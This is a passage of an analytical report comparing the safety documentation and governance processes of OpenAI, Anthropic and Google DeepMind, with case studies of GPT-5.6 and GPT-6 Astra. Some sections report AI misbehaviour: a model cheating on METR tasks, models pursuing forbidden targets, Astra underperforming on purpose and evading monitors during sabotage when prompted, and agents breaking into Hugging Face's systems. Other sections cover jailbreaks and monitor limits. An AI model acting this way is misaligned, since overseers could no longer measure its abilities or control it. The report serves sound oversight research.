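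The tests also vary in strength. The system oversight test is demanding because it assumes a hostile agent, so its result does not depend on the model's good intentions. The system architecture test is based on the sensible inference that a model that cannot escape a weakened version of the controls is unlikely to escape the full version. The evidence for value alignment, which consists partly of earlier deployments showing no significant sign of unexpected failures, is weaker because the lack of signs could also mean that nobody detected the failures.

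OpenAI calls the examples illustrative and warns readers not to treat them as a checklist. They cover only the High level, and none sets a threshold for passing. For example, monitors should catch harmful behaviour at a "high" rate, but OpenAI doesn't say how high. The security section lists required practices, such as encryption and limits on staff access, instead of claims.

### How close the reports come to a safety case

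Neither version of the framework uses the words "safety case". In the beta, a "case" is a submission to the SAG, such as a proposal for a new grade or a change to the framework. Version 2 uses "Safeguards case" once, in the table of Research Categories, without defining it. If a High or Critical model is found to be able or inclined to undermine its safeguards, the Safeguards case may have to be robust to that.

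OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its paired reports parallel Anthropic's. At the time, Anthropic required each report to make an affirmative case, but OpenAI did not adopt that requirement.

| Part of a safety case | Capabilities Report | Safeguards Report |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Not required | Partly: an assessment of residual risk |
| Sub-claims | Not required | Partly: safeguards matched to routes to harm, with optional claims in the appendix |
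| Evidence | Test results | Details about how well safeguards work |
| Reasoning | Partly: notes on how to interpret the results | Not required, apart from notable limitations |
| Stated use and setting | Not required | The proposed deployment |

The Safeguards Report has most of the material a safety case needs, but neither report has to explain why the evidence justifies the conclusion. A Capabilities Report could consist of a table of scores and a few notes, with nothing to show that the tests would have found a dangerous ability if the model had one.

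Some of that reasoning may appear later, since OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and the reasons for it. But the SAG would then be writing part of the argument it is supposed to review. In a conventional safety case, the developer has to state and defend a conclusion, which gives the reviewer a specific claim to challenge. Under OpenAI's process, staff can supply evidence and leave the SAG to decide what conclusion it supports.

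The public gets less information than the SAG does. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked area, its reasoning for major deployment decisions and, if a model is above the High threshold, information about safeguards. It may redact or summarise this information, and it does not promise to publish the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report.

### When leadership disagrees with the SAG

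In February, two months before version 2, OpenAI (2025) described the SAG as a cross-functional body that evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigation strategies. The SAG only advises, while leadership makes the final decision about deployment and can accept any residual risk.

Leadership can reject the SAG's recommendations. It can also decide without the SAG's participation, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. In the beta, leadership was supposed to consult the Board about these appointments, but version 2 drops that step.

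The Board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. It can review them and demand reports, and the Board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This authority is real, but the committee has to choose to use it. Version 2 does not require leadership to delay a release while the committee reviews a disagreement, or even to tell the committee about it. The beta had promised to give the Board appropriate documentation without being asked, as well as a monthly report, but version 2 includes neither promise.

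Employees can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, so some could find out that leadership had rejected the SAG's advice. The public might not find out, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a deployment but not the SAG's recommendation.

Version 2 also no longer mentions the Preparedness team or identifies who writes the reports. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team still existed.

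Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that version 2 requests some safety measures of OpenAI but demands none. Their test for a demand is too strict to be very informative, because it relies partly on the framework being only a PDF, which is true of every voluntary policy. They also argued that dropping the "medium" grade encourages OpenAI to release medium-risk models. But the beta already allowed such releases, and OpenAI had released o1 with medium grades for weapons and persuasion.

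Coggins and colleagues criticised the decision process more strongly. The CEO, or the CEO's delegate, appoints the advisers, controls the resources for the work and can ignore the result. They also doubted that the Board would be an effective check, since it had publicly tried and failed to hold the CEO to account in 2023.

### Outside review

In the beta, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit the scorecard tests and the safeguards, either by reproducing the results or by checking the methods. The SAG would decide how often, with no minimum frequency. The examples assumed that OpenAI could find suitable auditors.

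Version 2 makes outside testing and review of capabilities and safeguards optional. OpenAI will have outsiders test a model's capabilities or attack its safeguards if it decides that a deployment warrants this and good testing is available. The SAG "may opt" to get independent experts' opinions on the evidence. OpenAI does require regular third-party audits of its security controls for High models, but no outside organisation has to read either report or judge whether it supports the decision to deploy.

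OpenAI has since gone beyond these requirements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models.

### Adjusting to a competitor

Version 2 lets OpenAI change its safeguards if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI argues that such a model could significantly raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce that risk.

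The company first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened. It can then adjust its requirements in that area only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledges the change publicly;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, said of the update that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that the company based its decisions on competition rather than safety. OpenAI had anticipated the complaint about a race and presented the last condition as its way of avoiding one.

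That condition would not be enough by itself. Suppose 1,000 people a year want help with an attack, and a rival's safeguards stop half of them. The 500 who fail then try OpenAI's model. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of them, 5 more succeed, for a total of 505. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards so that they stop only 60%, another 200 succeed and the total is 700. OpenAI's safeguards would still be more protective than its rival's, but the risk would be much higher.

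The calculation assumes that someone who fails with one model still has a fair chance with the other. If everyone who could beat OpenAI's safeguards could also beat the rival's, relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would add no risk. The clause therefore depends mostly on the first condition, and OpenAI judges whether it has met that condition. No outside organisation has to agree, and the Board does not have to approve the change.

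Competitors' models can also affect decisions when OpenAI does not invoke the competitor clause. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it has to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other companies' safeguards. OpenAI does not explain how this relates to the clause. The SAG could conceivably accept weaker safeguards because a competitor's model had already raised the baseline risk, without OpenAI formally adjusting its requirements or telling the public.

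## OpenAI's reports in use, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI keeps its Safeguards Reports internal and publishes a summary of each in the model's system card. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes its safeguards section as a "public summary of our internal Safeguards Report" and explains that it leaves out details that could help attackers. The cards also contain the test results and indicative thresholds that a Capabilities Report should include, but OpenAI does not present them as a summary of one. Outsiders can therefore see much of the evidence, but not how OpenAI weighed it in the internal reports or what doubts those reports contain.

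### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

ChatGPT agent was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology. It had a remote browser, a terminal for running code, and access to users' accounts on services such as Google Drive. OpenAI chose the High rating as a precaution, saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the threshold for High.

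The agent did about as well as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had not treated o3 as High. OpenAI therefore based the new rating more on a cautious reading of the evidence than on a jump in scores. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, but its policy required it to act when it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI's framework has no such general rule, so the company deserves some credit for taking the precaution anyway.

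After the rating, OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was too weak to do severe harm, so the case for release depended on the safeguards. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse requests with both harmless and dangerous uses, ran classifiers and reasoning monitors on all the agent's traffic, and set up a process for acting against abusive accounts. The framework allowed release only if such measures sufficiently minimised the risk, so releasing the agent amounted to a claim that they did.

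*Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the precautionary rating, the detailed system card and the extensive outside red-teaming. It left open several questions whose answers would determine whether the safeguards could prevent misuse without blocking useful work. OpenAI soon gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary rating.

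### What the GPT-5.6 tests showed

A year later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in two stages. At the US government's request, it began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026. It opened the models to everyone on 9 July. The family has three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, in descending order of capability. OpenAI treated all three as High in biology and cybersecurity, and as below High in AI self-improvement.

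OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) gives the biology results in detail. Four tests cover the practical laboratory knowledge that OpenAI thinks a novice would lack.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of 36 experts | 55.5% |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory protocols | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 43.5% |
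| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 80%, from experts' most common answers | 84.1%, counting refusals as correct |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.0% |

The models passed three of the four thresholds, but that result is weaker than it looks. OpenAI thinks the last two tests may be saturated, meaning that models have reached scores at which the tests no longer distinguish between them. The hands-on test has only 60 questions, so the margin of error on a score of 84.1% is about nine points either way. That score also came from Terra, which is less capable than Sol. A year of further testing had not settled whether OpenAI's models crossed the High threshold. OpenAI again called the High rating precautionary and said that studies of people working in real laboratories might still overturn it.

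OpenAI made an inability argument for the Critical level. GPT-5.6 passed none of three tests of biological design. In cybersecurity, Sol spent days searching widely used, hardened software for flaws and found credible ones, but it never built a complete working attack, which OpenAI counted as evidence against a Critical rating. On 1 September, OpenAI reported that its next major model had built such attacks.

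The evidence on self-improvement was weaker. METR tried to measure how long a software task Sol could complete alone, but the model cheated so often that METR did not consider the result robust. Using other test results and incident reports that OpenAI shared, METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgment helps to rule out the Critical level, but it gives much less support to OpenAI's conclusion that Sol was below High, a threshold that a model can reach by helping each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would.

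### The GPT-5.6 safeguards argument

OpenAI assumed that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so frequent refusals and bans would hinder them. It also assumed that serious help with a cyberattack would take dozens to hundreds of turns. OpenAI reasoned that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of turns.

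This is true only if a failed turn ends the attempt. Suppose an attacker gets past the safeguards on 90% of turns and needs 50 successful turns. If the first failure leads to a ban, the chance of finishing is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. If the attacker can rephrase and try again, finishing takes about 56 tries on average (50 ÷ 0.9). The argument therefore depends heavily on how quickly OpenAI restricts or bans accounts, and the card gives no figures for that.

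OpenAI also used several layers of protection. It trained the models to refuse dangerous requests and trained its classifiers separately so that the two would be less likely to make the same mistakes. For Sol and Terra, it added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can interrupt an answer while the model is writing it. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology material and 80.6% of the dangerous cyber material.

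A universal jailbreak would undermine the argument about cost, because an attacker could reuse it on every turn. OpenAI searched for such jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip. The best one it found hardly reduced Sol's performance on a hacking benchmark. With blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak initially succeeded on 10% of the tasks, and after OpenAI made changes it succeeded on none.

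The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and it could see in real time how the classifiers labelled each message. Ordinary attackers lack this access, so they would probably take longer to find a jailbreak. OpenAI's stated aim was to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort", but it did not estimate how much longer they would need than AISI. Readers therefore cannot judge whether hours of work by AISI correspond to days or months for a criminal.

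OpenAI nevertheless determined that the safeguards were sufficient for general release. The internal report informed that decision and the recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI did not publish. At the preview stage, OpenAI had claimed only that the safeguards were sufficient "for the preview period". The July card added the AISI findings and tests by four private red-teaming organisations, whose discoveries OpenAI said it had addressed before launch. Deciding in two stages was sensible because a service for a few known partners is much easier to defend than one open to the public.

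SecureBio, which also tested Sol, concluded that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. These experts fall between OpenAI's thresholds, because the High threshold covers novices and the Critical threshold covers experts creating new threats. OpenAI's threat model includes experts working with known threats as an additional scenario of concern, but the framework has no threshold for that scenario.

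### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also describes how the company reports on its models, manages security, responds to incidents, consults outside experts and updates the framework.

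OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. The newer document applies the relevant parts of the framework to specific legal duties. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, for which the framework sets no thresholds. OpenAI removed persuasion, a risk closely related to harmful manipulation, from the framework in 2025, and loss of control is not one of the framework's three tracked areas.

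OpenAI's announcement mentions model reporting but not the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report. The new framework does not seem to have replaced them, since six weeks later OpenAI based its decision about GPT-5.6 partly on a Safeguards Report.

### Critical capability and the paused training run

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved how it isolated and monitored its systems. Astra, the model it was preparing for release, had not taken part in the break-in.

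On the night of 6 August, after a few days of new tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The announcement came with the stricter security rules, monitoring and pauses described earlier.

OpenAI had also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that the run was still on hold and that OpenAI was preparing a new Preparedness Framework. Under the company's new monitoring rules, a process flagged by a security alert stops unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing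 cost of the work it covered.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

These dates matter because the April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI continued smaller projects on Astra throughout, under tighter controls, and it had chosen the safeguards and restarted the run before it confirmed the Critical rating. This may be a reasonable way to apply the rule, since the rating was uncertain for most of August. But OpenAI wrote the standard for Critical safeguards when it had a finished model to release, and the pressure to settle for achievable safeguards was greatest then.

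OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised framework by early December. Since the GPT-6.2 system card still uses the old thresholds, the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report seem to remain the required documents. OpenAI has not said whether the new version will change them.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind the rating. Experts asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and a hardened operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had built an attack that escaped the browser's protections, but the experts then found that the browser build they were testing lacked some of the usual defences. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Astra took no more than 12 hours to find flaws in the operating system and use one to gain higher privileges.

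Irregular, a security lab that tests AI models, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have used that finding to argue for a High rating, but it gave more weight to its own experts' results and chose a stricter rating.

### What OpenAI claimed about safeguards at Critical

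The Astra card again summarizes an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI states that the report informed the SAG's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for public launch. The argument has to cover both harm that Astra causes at a malicious user's direction and harm it causes without any such instruction.

OpenAI claims that Astra is much harder for malicious users to jailbreak. Astra refused 91.5% of one set of hostile cyber prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing attacks, and the company says it put mitigations in place. AISI had beaten the GPT-5.6 safeguards every time it tested them, but the safeguards section does not report a repeat of those tests on Astra. A repeat would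 have been the most useful evidence of improvement.

OpenAI also reserves Astra's most sensitive cyber abilities for approved security professionals. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack on a known flaw or similar target under the ordinary safeguards, and 92% with approved access. For approved users, the safety argument depends mostly on vetting and account security, and OpenAI acknowledges in its threat model that attackers could take over a trusted account.

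To address the danger from the model itself, OpenAI relies first on trust and then on control. OpenAI placed tempting but forbidden targets near very difficult hacking tasks. In the results it published before launch, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. For control, a monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions when customers let the model use tools, and can pause or end the conversation.

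OpenAI acknowledges that this layer has limits. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage. The monitor also runs alongside the model instead of checking each action beforehand, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

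OpenAI responds that Astra did these things when testers pushed it to, and otherwise breaks safety rules less often than Sol. This is reassuring about ordinary use. But a monitor is most needed when a model's alignment has failed, and a badly misaligned model would have reason to evade the monitor without being pushed. The second layer therefore protects less against such a model than against one that is merely careless.

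Undetected underperformance is also a problem for the judgements about Astra's abilities. OpenAI used test results to conclude that the model was below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement, which now depends partly on Astra not deliberately underperforming in those tests. On 9 September, six days after launch, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

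### GPT-6.2 Astra

The contents of Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), show that OpenAI organised the GPT-6.2 card in much the same way but added self-improvement to the threat modelling in the safeguards section. The threat modelling in the September Astra card had covered only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

An outside test led OpenAI to strengthen one of GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards before release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October, 22 days before launch. It asked the model for help getting dangerous genetic sequences past the checks that DNA suppliers run. With the external classifiers off, an early version rarely refused. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

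The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would probably not have noticed the weakness. But a layered argument depends on one layer working when another fails. Testing only the complete system would not have revealed that one layer was barely working on this task, and a jailbreak that got past the classifiers could have succeeded.

### The dispute over who does this work

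OpenAI changed its arrangements for assessing these risks during the same summer. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team and said that research leaders for all three tracked areas reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives both accounts and notes that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

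The two sides seem to agree that different people lead the work in different areas, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. TNW gives a fair argument for each arrangement. A single team can see how risks combine and is easier to hold responsible, while specialists who work beside the engineers may notice problems sooner and have more influence over what happens next. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

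David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company by early October. Digital Market Reports wrote that he had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The training pauses that summer support the second claim.

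## How the documents compare with each other and with a full safety case

Suppose Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each trained the same new model and want to release it in six weeks. In an early trial, 40 people with no training in biology try to plan how to make a harmless stand-in for a biological weapon. Nine of the 20 who have the model produce a workable plan, compared with four of the 20 who have only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 9% of the time. The result is worrying but does not settle whether the model gives novices serious help.

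### One model under three frameworks

At Anthropic, the trial might change very little. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that can give novices this kind of help, and its most capable models already have them. The Responsible Scaling Officer would have to approve the release, based on the company's risk assessments. If the model was significantly more capable than those for which Anthropic had already published an analysis, the company would also publish one on release.

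Each Risk Report covers the models on sale at a cut-off date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report can come up to six months later. A model released the day after a cut-off could therefore be on sale for about seven months before a report covered it.

The GovAI team member's commentary on *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes Google's process in five steps. The company identifies a risk, assesses it without counting safeguards, adds safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and decides whether to accept it. The second step determines what Google must write. If Google concluded that the model had reached its Critical Capability Level (CCL) for weapons, it would have to write a safety case. If it thought the model could help only with attacks that do "significant" harm, below "severe", a residual risk assessment would be enough. If it put the model below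 both levels, it would need neither. The trial is so small that Google could use it to defend any of these conclusions.

At OpenAI, the result would go into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could treat the model as High straight away or first ask for a slower study, perhaps in a real laboratory. A High rating would require a Safeguards Report.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
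|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Risk assessment before release; Risk Report later | Safety case and residual risk assessment, if the model reaches the CCL | Capabilities Report; also a Safeguards Report if the model is High |
| Author | In-house specialists | Not stated | Unnamed staff |
| Reviewer | Other staff and usually trusted outsiders, for the Risk Report | An unnamed "governance function" | SAG |
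| Approver | RSO for the release; CEO and RSO for the Risk Report | The same governance function | OpenAI Leadership |
| Who can overrule whom | Presumably the Board can overrule the CEO and RSO; the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must both approve the Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role | Not stated | Leadership can reject the SAG's advice; the Board can reverse leadership's decision |
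| Must release wait? | For the RSO's approval, but not for the Risk Report | Yes, if the model reaches the CCL | Yes, if the model is High |
| What the public sees | An analysis on release if the model is significantly more capable; later a Risk Report with redactions disclosed | No promise to publish the safety case; in practice, a model card and a safety report | Test results and information about safeguards in a system card, but not the two reports |

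None of the three current frameworks has a general rule that unclear evidence of this kind counts as crossing the threshold. All three companies would probably add protections anyway. OpenAI has repeatedly rated models High in biology without definitive evidence, Google says it adds protections when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, and Anthropic would keep its ASL-3 measures.

The approval chains would matter more if someone inside the company objected to a release. Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak two days before launch and wants a delay, but the executives think it can be fixed afterwards. At OpenAI, leadership could go ahead even if the SAG sided with the tester. At Google, the reviewers could block the release by finding the safety case inadequate, though outsiders do not know who the reviewers are or whether anyone can overrule them.

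At Anthropic, the tester could take a suspected breach of the policy to an executive who does not report to the RSO. The Board gets quarterly updates on such reports, and prompt notice of any breach that Anthropic confirms and considers a material safety risk. But an executive who makes a poor judgement about a jailbreak has not necessarily broken the policy, so this route might not help.

### The same words with different meanings

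The companies would also label this model differently. If it did help novices make known weapons, OpenAI would call it High, while Google could say it had reached a *Critical* Capability Level. OpenAI reserves Critical for more dangerous abilities. According to policy extracts collected by METR, Microsoft rates a model High if it helps someone with a science education make a known weapon, and Critical if it makes this much easier for a low-skilled person.

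"Threshold" can mean a dangerous ability or just a warning sign of one, as with OpenAI's indicative thresholds and Google's alert thresholds. A model can therefore pass several warning thresholds, as GPT-5.6 did in biology, before its developer is sure that it has the dangerous ability.

OpenAI and Google use nearly the same baseline to measure how much a model helps novices. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI, but few people had access to a capable chatbot in 2021. Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline in its threshold for new kinds of weapons, and doesn't specify a baseline in its threshold for known weapons. If novices succeed 10% of the time with 2021 tools, 16% with 2023 models and 20% with a new model, the new model adds ten percentage points over the 2021 baseline but only four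 over the 2023 one.

The companies also differ in how they define the harm. OpenAI counts the death or grave injury of thousands of people as severe harm. Anthropic used a similar scale for "catastrophe" in 2023, but now uses "catastrophic risk" generally for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that killed 5,000 people would be severe by OpenAI's definition but might not be catastrophic by Anthropic's. Google does not define "severe". If two companies both call the risk low, it therefore doesn't follow that their models are equally safe.

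"Safeguards Report" is the most misleading of the shared terms, because Anthropic's version had to argue that the safeguards met a standard, while OpenAI's does not have to argue for a conclusion.

Google's "acceptable" risk and OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" risk mean much the same thing, since both leave the company to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic now has to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. This is a different question, because a company could answer yes about a model it considers quite dangerous if it expected large benefits.

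Anthropic's old "affirmative case", the "strong argument" it now recommends to the industry, and Google's "safety case" all mean an argument that positively supports a conclusion about safety. They differ mainly in whether a release depends on them. Google cannot release a model that has reached a CCL until its reviewers accept a safety case, but Anthropic can usually release a model without making the strong argument. Williams and Freund point out that the contents of a Risk Report look broadly consistent with what companies are expected to report under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The law may therefore make the companies' documents more alike.

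### Five tests of a safety case

A full safety case makes an explicit claim, justifies it with evidence, and goes to someone who can reject it. None of the three frameworks requires all of this. Google DeepMind has the firmest rule about release. Anthropic publishes the fullest reasoning and has the best rules for keeping its documents up to date. OpenAI has the clearest record of preparing a safeguards document before releasing a model it considers dangerous.

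| Test | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit claim with a stated acceptable level of risk | Text: partly. Practice: partly | Text: partly. Practice: partly |
| Reasoning that links the evidence to the claim | Text: yes. Practice: mostly | Text: partly. Practice: partly | Text: no. Practice: partly |
| Reviewer independent of the author | Text: only in some cases. Practice: partly | Text: unclear. Practice: once, for a research paper | Text: weakly. Practice: partly |
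| Release depends on acceptance | Text: partly. Practice: partly | Text: yes, at a CCL. Practice: no known example | Text: yes, at High. Practice: yes |
| Upkeep after release | Text: yes. Practice: yes, but slowly | Text: partly. Practice: partly | Text: partly. Practice: partly |

All three companies state conclusions about safety, but none says how much risk it would accept. A usable limit must specify both the size of a harm and its likelihood. For example, a company could require that its model have less than a one in 100,000 chance per year of helping cause an attack that kills more than a thousand people. OpenAI specifies the size but not the likelihood, and Google specifies neither. Anthropic describes the likelihood in words but does not name a rating that would stop a release. It raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, but its policy attached no automatic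 consequence to the change.

In practice, the companies have not clearly defined what counts as safe enough. Google DeepMind's paper on scheming makes a precise claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro but does not define severe harm. OpenAI's system cards conclude that safeguards are sufficient without stating what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. Even without a numerical target for catastrophic risk, a company could set limits on things it can measure or estimate, such as the number of days a year on which a universal jailbreak is publicly available. Anthropic estimated that number in 2025 but did not commit to a limit.

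Anthropic does best on reasoning. It has to give its reasoning about each threat, and its August argument on misalignment is the most explicit that any of the three companies has published about its current models. METR (2026) reviewed the February report and found Anthropic's work on automated research less convincing. Mowshowitz complained that, at several points in the August report, Anthropic essentially concedes his objections but still reaches the same conclusions. A method like Assurance 2.0 could help, because it would require the company to address any objection it concedes.

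Google's definition of a safety case calls for an "assessable" argument but does not specify a structure. The scheming paper shows that Google DeepMind can write an argument whose logic outsiders can check, but the company has not published an equivalent one for a model at a CCL. OpenAI does not require this kind of reasoning in either report, though it included some in the GPT-5.6 card's argument about the cost of long attacks.

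Independent review is the weakest point for all three. Anthropic requires outside review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the automated research threshold, or if the LTBT asks for it. According to Mowshowitz, the LTBT had not asked for a review of the August report, and he thought it should at least ask for one next time. METR reviewed two sections of that report anyway. Google does not say whether its reviewers are independent of the people who write its safety cases. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews the reports, but leadership appoints its members and can ignore their advice.

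Outsiders would probably still test the model in the example, as they have tested earlier models from all three companies. SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, led OpenAI to fix a weak safeguard before launch. But testers usually report on what a model or safeguard did in their tests. None of the frameworks would ordinarily require an outsider to read the company's whole argument about biological weapons and judge whether it justified release.

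Google's text sets the strongest condition for release, since a model at a CCL cannot be released externally until the governance function accepts its safety case. However, Google judged the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models to be below every CCL, so the rule did not apply to them. OpenAI's condition is a little weaker because the executives who want to release a model also decide whether its safeguards are sufficient. But OpenAI has used its procedure repeatedly, and a Safeguards Report informed the decision before the general release of both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

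Anthropic requires the RSO's approval before it releases a model, but does not require a finished Risk Report. It published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 after customers had started using the model. The recent pause reported by CyberScoop shows that Anthropic will sometimes hold back a model when its policy does not clearly require it to. The pause is an encouraging sign of its leaders' judgement, but an outsider could not have predicted it from the policy and cannot use the policy to tell when the pause should end.

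Anthropic has the best rules on upkeep, because it has to disclose noteworthy departures from its stated safeguards in each new Risk Report. If a departure is permanent, Anthropic should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that it does not significantly increase risk. In August these rules led Anthropic to disclose the gap in its weapons classifiers, which was embarrassing and useful. The disclosure shows the limits of periodic reports, since Anthropic had published its first Risk Report while the gap was still open.

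Google's rules are looser because they do not require it to update a safety case after release. It reran its stealth and awareness tests on Gemini 3 Pro but did not publish a revised safety case. OpenAI has to revisit its reports if a change to a model means they no longer reasonably apply. It often updates its system cards, but it keeps the internal reports private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it updates those as well.

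### What comparative studies found

Most comparisons of the frameworks look at what the policies contain, which is easier to measure than the quality of the arguments written under them. The broadest, METR's *Common Elements*, came out in August 2024 and was updated in December 2025. It records which of twelve developers' policies include each of nine elements and quotes the relevant passages side by side.

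| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation of a model's abilities | 7 |

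Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have all nine elements, as do Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The count separates these six from companies with fewer elements, but it cannot rank the three against each other, because a named board with the power to block a release and a much vaguer promise of oversight would both count as accountability. None of the nine elements is a written argument that a model is safe, so the count is not direct evidence about safety cases.

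The December edition is also out of date for two of the three companies, since it used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google's. Anthropic has since changed its conditions for halting development a great deal, and the main ones that remain depend on what its competitors do.

Researchers have also examined single frameworks more closely. The study of OpenAI's 2025 framework by Coggins and colleagues contains little about how OpenAI differs from its competitors. The GovAI commentary on version 3.1 of Google's framework makes a more useful comparison. Its author thinks Google could explain more about how it assesses the overall risk from its models, and suggests that it publish something like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

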